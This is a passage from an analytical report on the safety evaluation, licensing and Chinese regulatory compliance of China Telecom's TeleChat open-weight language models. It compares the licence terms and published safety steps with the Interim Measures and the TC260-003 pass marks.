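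The report does not test how further fine-tuning affects safety, which is a more serious gap for a model with open weights. Training on new data can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally. A company that adapts the 7B model to answer customers' questions could end up with a less cautious model than the one it downloaded. The team could have measured this by fine-tuning the model on ordinary data and repeating its safety test.

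None of these gaps appear in the workshop paper's limitations section. Its only caveat is that the evaluation "may not fully capture" how TeleChat performs in real use. A separate ethics statement includes a promise to keep monitoring bias, privacy and misinformation.

### Independent tests and later models

A limited search found no independent safety tests of TeleChat. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models for *ChineseSafe*, including several from Qwen and Baichuan, but no TeleChat model. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark that shares its name with China Telecom's institute, covers 14 models, all from other developers. The European Open Source AI Index has an entry for TeleChat2.5, but it assesses openness rather than safety. For example, it records that the pretraining data is unspecified and that no base model is available.

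China Telecom's later reports do not supply the missing safety evidence. In their July 2025 report on TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1, Wang and colleagues tested the base models on 19 benchmarks and the chat models on four, and none of these is a safety benchmark. The closest is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Touvron and colleagues had counted it among their safety tests, but the TeleChat team lists it under common sense. The team's 115-billion-parameter base model scored 62.6 at best, against 71.0 for Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B, and the 35-billion model scored about 13 points below its Qwen counterpart. These scores are for the models before fine-tuning, so the finished chat models may do better or worse.

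AlignBench, one of the four tests for the chat models, has 683 questions covering areas such as writing, mathematics, role play and professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe it as measuring alignment with human values and real-world needs. T1-115B scored 8.22, ahead of 7.91 for OpenAI's o1-mini, which suggests that it gives helpful answers in Chinese but isn't evidence that those answers are safe. The other three tests cover mathematics, following precise instructions and calling software tools.

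*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes only how the team and Huawei trained the TeleChat3 models. Its long section on "accuracy verification" explains how engineers checked that the arithmetic matched across different chips and different ways of dividing the work between them. It gives no safety or ability test results for the finished models. Dangerous uses of the first TeleChat models were unlikely because those models had low ability. That offers little reassurance about TeleChat3, whose largest model has 1.1 trillion parameters, more than 90 times as many as TeleChat-12B.

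## How do the release terms and safety steps fit Chinese rules?

TeleChat's download pages are labelled Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a work. But on its model page, Tele-AI tells users to follow the TeleChat Model Community Licence Agreement, which requires approval for commercial use. The page also has a notice about national security, filing and liability that only makes sense in the context of Chinese chatbot regulation.

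### A licence that conflicts with its label

A company that wants to use TeleChat commercially has to email China Telecom the application documents the community licence requires. If China Telecom approves, the company gets a non-exclusive, worldwide copyright licence that it can't transfer or sublicense and that China Telecom can revoke. Apache 2.0 needs no application, allows sublicensing and is irrevocable, so the two licences conflict on most points that matter to a business.

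The two sets of terms would be compatible if Apache 2.0 applied only to the code and the community licence to the weights. Some developers split their terms this way, but Tele-AI does not mention doing so on its page. China Telecom's cloud platform, ctyun.cn, repeats the community terms for TeleChat-12B, so they do not look like a leftover from an early draft. A cautious company would apply for the licence, but another might search Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, for models with an Apache label and read no further. It might not even see the community licence, because Tele-AI includes a copy with *telechat-7B-int8*, a compressed version of the 7B model, but not with *TeleChat-12B-int8*.

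The conflict matters for safety because Apache 2.0 doesn't limit what people use a work for. If that license applies to the weights, the restrictions in the notice are probably not binding.

### The notice

In the notice, Tele-AI tells people not to use TeleChat, or models derived from it, for anything illegal or harmful to national or social security. It also asks them not to use TeleChat in internet services that have not gone through security review and filing (bei'an), which means registering with the internet regulator after a security assessment. Tele-AI disclaims responsibility for any problem caused by using the models, including data security problems, "public opinion" risks and misuse.

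Tele-AI uploaded the community licence with the release on 10 January 2024, according to the commit log of the 7B download page. The wording of the notice above is from mid-2024, and Tele-AI had edited the 7B page again on 20 March, so the January version may have been different. The best place to check the original wording is the README of another compressed version, Tele-AI's *telechat-7B-int4*, which has no logged edits after 10 January.

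China Telecom almost certainly adapted the notice from an earlier one. The download page for Baichuan 2 has nearly the same text, including the mention of public opinion risks. Baichuan begins its version by stating that its team has built no applications on the models. Tele-AI left this out, and China Telecom could hardly have said the same, since it was already selling AI products.

The commercial licences are also nearly identical, but Baichuan lists conditions for applicants on its page. An applicant's services must have fewer than one million daily users, it must not be a software or cloud provider, and it must not pass the licence on without permission. China Telecom would not have qualified because it has a large cloud business. Tele-AI's page has no such list. Baichuan also explicitly tells users to follow both Apache 2.0 and its community licence, but does not resolve the conflict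 between them.

Because so much of the text is borrowed, readers can learn little from it about the risks China Telecom itself saw in TeleChat. The borrowing suggests that by early 2024 Chinese developers had a standard way of releasing weights under the new rules.

### What the Interim Measures require

The main Chinese rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, almost five months before the TeleChat report.

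China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. A provider is any organisation or person that uses the technology to offer such a service, including through a programming interface.

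It is unclear whether someone who only publishes weights counts as a provider. Weights produce no output until somebody runs them, which suggests that the provider is whoever does so. But the definition of a provider also covers services offered through "other means", and a regulator could stretch this to include downloads. China Telecom's notice fits the first view, since it is written as if the filing duty arises with the internet service.

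Providers must keep out content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to subversion or separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. They must take steps against discrimination, including when they choose training data. They must get that data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also work to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. If people label data by hand, the provider must write clear labeling rules, train the labelers and spot-check their work.

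A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also needs a security assessment and a filing. The definition is vague enough to cover most public chatbots. If inspectors ask, providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and the inspectors must keep what they learn confidential.

### Pass marks for a chatbot

The test questions and pass marks came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, in its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The Interim Measures contain neither. TC260 published a draft in October 2023, three months before the TeleChat report, and the final text at the end of February 2024, about a month before the report's second version.

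TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers where mistakes are especially serious, such as in medical services.

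Before collecting data from a source, a provider has to check a sample of it, and must reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or harmful. The finished dataset and the model then go through further checks.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
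| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | at most 5% refused |

The samples are large enough that luck matters little. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of all test questions would reach 90% on a random sample of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. Providers write their own question banks, which is a bigger weakness because a company could pass by writing easy questions.

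The limit on refusals applies to questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health. A chatbot that refuses all political questions would therefore fail, and both the security filter and the annotators' rule may have pushed TeleChat toward refusing them.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, along with separate standards on training data and annotation. It has the same title as TC260-003 apart from a prefix, and it keeps the list of 31 risks. As a recommended standard, it is not binding in itself, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has a strong reason to follow it. TeleChat's first models came out long before it took effect, so TC260-003 and its draft are the fairer comparison.

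### How TeleChat's safety steps compare

Wang and colleagues cite none of these rules, so any match between their safety steps and the rules is an inference. The last column of the table below refers to everything China Telecom published about the first TeleChat models.

| Requirement | What China Telecom published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep illegal and harmful text out of training data | Classifiers removed it, but there are no figures on how well they worked | partly documented |
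| Lawful data sources | Types of source, and a general assurance that the team did its best to comply | partly documented |
| Consent or another legal basis for personal data | Unspecified "obfuscation techniques" | partly documented |
| Steps against discrimination | A claim that better cleaning made the 12B model's data less biased | partly documented |
| Clear rules for annotators | One rule, on sensitive topics | partly documented |
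| Training for annotators and checks on their work | Training, a trial round and a two-stage review | documented |
| Security assessment | No assessment, only a later safety score for the 12B model | absent |
| Filing | A request that users file their own services | absent |

The match is closest on annotation, but this is weak evidence that the team was following the rules, since any careful developer trains its annotators and checks their work. Meta did both for Llama 2 with no such rules to follow. The handling of political text is stronger evidence, because a developer would not obviously think to remove it from training data. China Telecom singled it out in both its filter and its instructions to annotators. Both mention it alongside violence, much as the Interim Measures list subversion and separatism alongside violence and obscenity.

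Even the filtering of politically sensitive text matches the rules only loosely. The Interim Measures prohibit particular kinds of political content, while "politically sensitive" could describe an ordinary news report about a protest. A filter that removes such reports goes further than the Measures require and may conflict with their requirement for diverse training data. It also removes more than TC260-003 would require. If 2% of a dataset is harmful, the dataset meets the 96% pass mark for manual checks without any filtering. The team may have been cautious while the standard was still a draft, or it may equally have reasoned that a political mistake would harm a state-owned company far more than losing some text.

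The nearest figure to a test result is the workshop paper's safety score of 75.4 for TeleChat-12B. If that is a percentage, the model would fall well short of the 90% pass mark. Baichuan2-7B would also fall short, yet by then Baichuan had opened a chat service to the public, which would have required a filing.

### Was there an assessment that the public never saw?

A lack of published test results is fairly normal under the Chinese system. A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents that a company submits when it files an algorithm, including a safety self-assessment and a separate text proposed for publication. Under TC260-003, providers also send their assessment to the regulator with the filing. China Telecom could have tested TeleChat thoroughly, submitted the results and seen no reason to include them in a technical report for other researchers.

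Confidentiality rules do not fully explain the missing safety results. The Interim Measures require inspectors to keep what they learn secret, but they do not stop a company from publishing its own results. Baichuan worked under the same rules and published a safety evaluation in 2023. The TeleChat Technical Report includes a whole table on the accuracy of its reward model and two safety examples, so safety results would have fit in it.

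Alternatively, the team may have done little safety testing before January 2024. This is plausible because the rules exempt work not offered to the public, so a team that saw itself as publishing research would not have needed an assessment. China Telecom's publications fit either explanation, and the filing record is the obvious place to look for more evidence.

Even a successful assessment might be weak evidence of how the downloadable weights behave. The rules cover services, and an operator can add keyword filters that block questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Those filters don't come with the weights. A service could pass every check in the table above even if the model alone would fail several.

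### Who has to file?

According to the Guangzhou guide, a company files a generative AI service through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national regulator. The national regulator then gives the service a number and adds it to a public list, which it updates regularly. The web page for that list dates from 2 April 2024, so anyone who downloaded TeleChat in January could not have consulted it then.

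A limited search found no filing record for a TeleChat service, but it did not cover the full list, so China Telecom may well have made a filing. The company had products that could have needed one. In China Telecom's *Sustainability Report 2023*, the chairman reports that it launched 12 specialised models for fields such as government administration, education and transport. A government assistant would probably need a filing if it answered citizens' questions, but probably not if only civil servants used it.

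China Telecom's own filing matters to people who download the weights, because TC260-003 requires a provider that builds a service on another company's foundation model to choose one that has been filed. If China Telecom never filed TeleChat, a company that fully followed the notice and applied for its own filing could still have failed because it used TeleChat.

The Guangzhou guide describes a lighter process, called registration, for services that directly call a model already on the list. This clearly suits a company that connects to someone else's model over the internet. A company that downloads TeleChat and fine-tunes it has changed the model, so it would probably need a full filing.

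A company that builds on another company's model can still have to file. Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) concerns a voice assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars that uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, the company behind China's version of TikTok. The assistant passed national filing as a product of Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company.

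The notice on TeleChat's page therefore mostly repeats what the law already requires of anyone running a public service, but it is broader in some ways. It isn't limited to mainland China, and it covers all internet services, while the filing rule covers only those that could influence public opinion. Taken literally, it would prevent a French company from putting TeleChat online, because France has no equivalent filing, though this was presumably not intended.

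### What a licence can do once people have the weights

Under the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal output has to stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. The provider also has to warn or suspend users who break the law. China Telecom can do this for a service on its own servers, but not for a copy of TeleChat on someone else's computer, and it would rarely know that the copy exists.

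Revoking a licence is a legal step that leaves the downloaded files working. It has some force against an established company that applied by email and wants to avoid court, but someone who wants to use TeleChat to write scams or abuse would never apply. China Telecom also can't recall a faulty version, so anyone who had downloaded the first 7B weights could keep using them after the company replaced them.

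This is true of all open weights. Once TeleChat is released, its safety depends on how it was trained and who runs it, and the licence adds little. The disclaimer reflects this, since China Telecom accepts no responsibility for what happens after the download.

### Terms for later models

Tele-AI's published terms for later models are simpler. The download page for its next-generation model, *TeleChat2-7B*, still has the Apache 2.0 label, but the files don't include a copy of the community licence. For TeleChat2.5, released in 2025, the European Open Source AI Index found no attached licence. By default, copyright law doesn't allow others to copy or change an unlicensed work, so a company that wants to build on TeleChat2.5 has a weaker legal basis than one that uses the first TeleChat, even though the first model's terms are confusing.

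According to the index, TeleChat2.5 also has no datasheet, a document describing where the training data came from and how it was prepared, and its model card consists mainly of usage instructions. The entry may contain mistakes, since its link for TeleChat2.5's training code leads to the repository of Qwen3, an Alibaba model. But if it is right about the data, outsiders know less about the training data for TeleChat2.5 than for the first TeleChat, because China Telecom released a sample of the first model's pretraining text.
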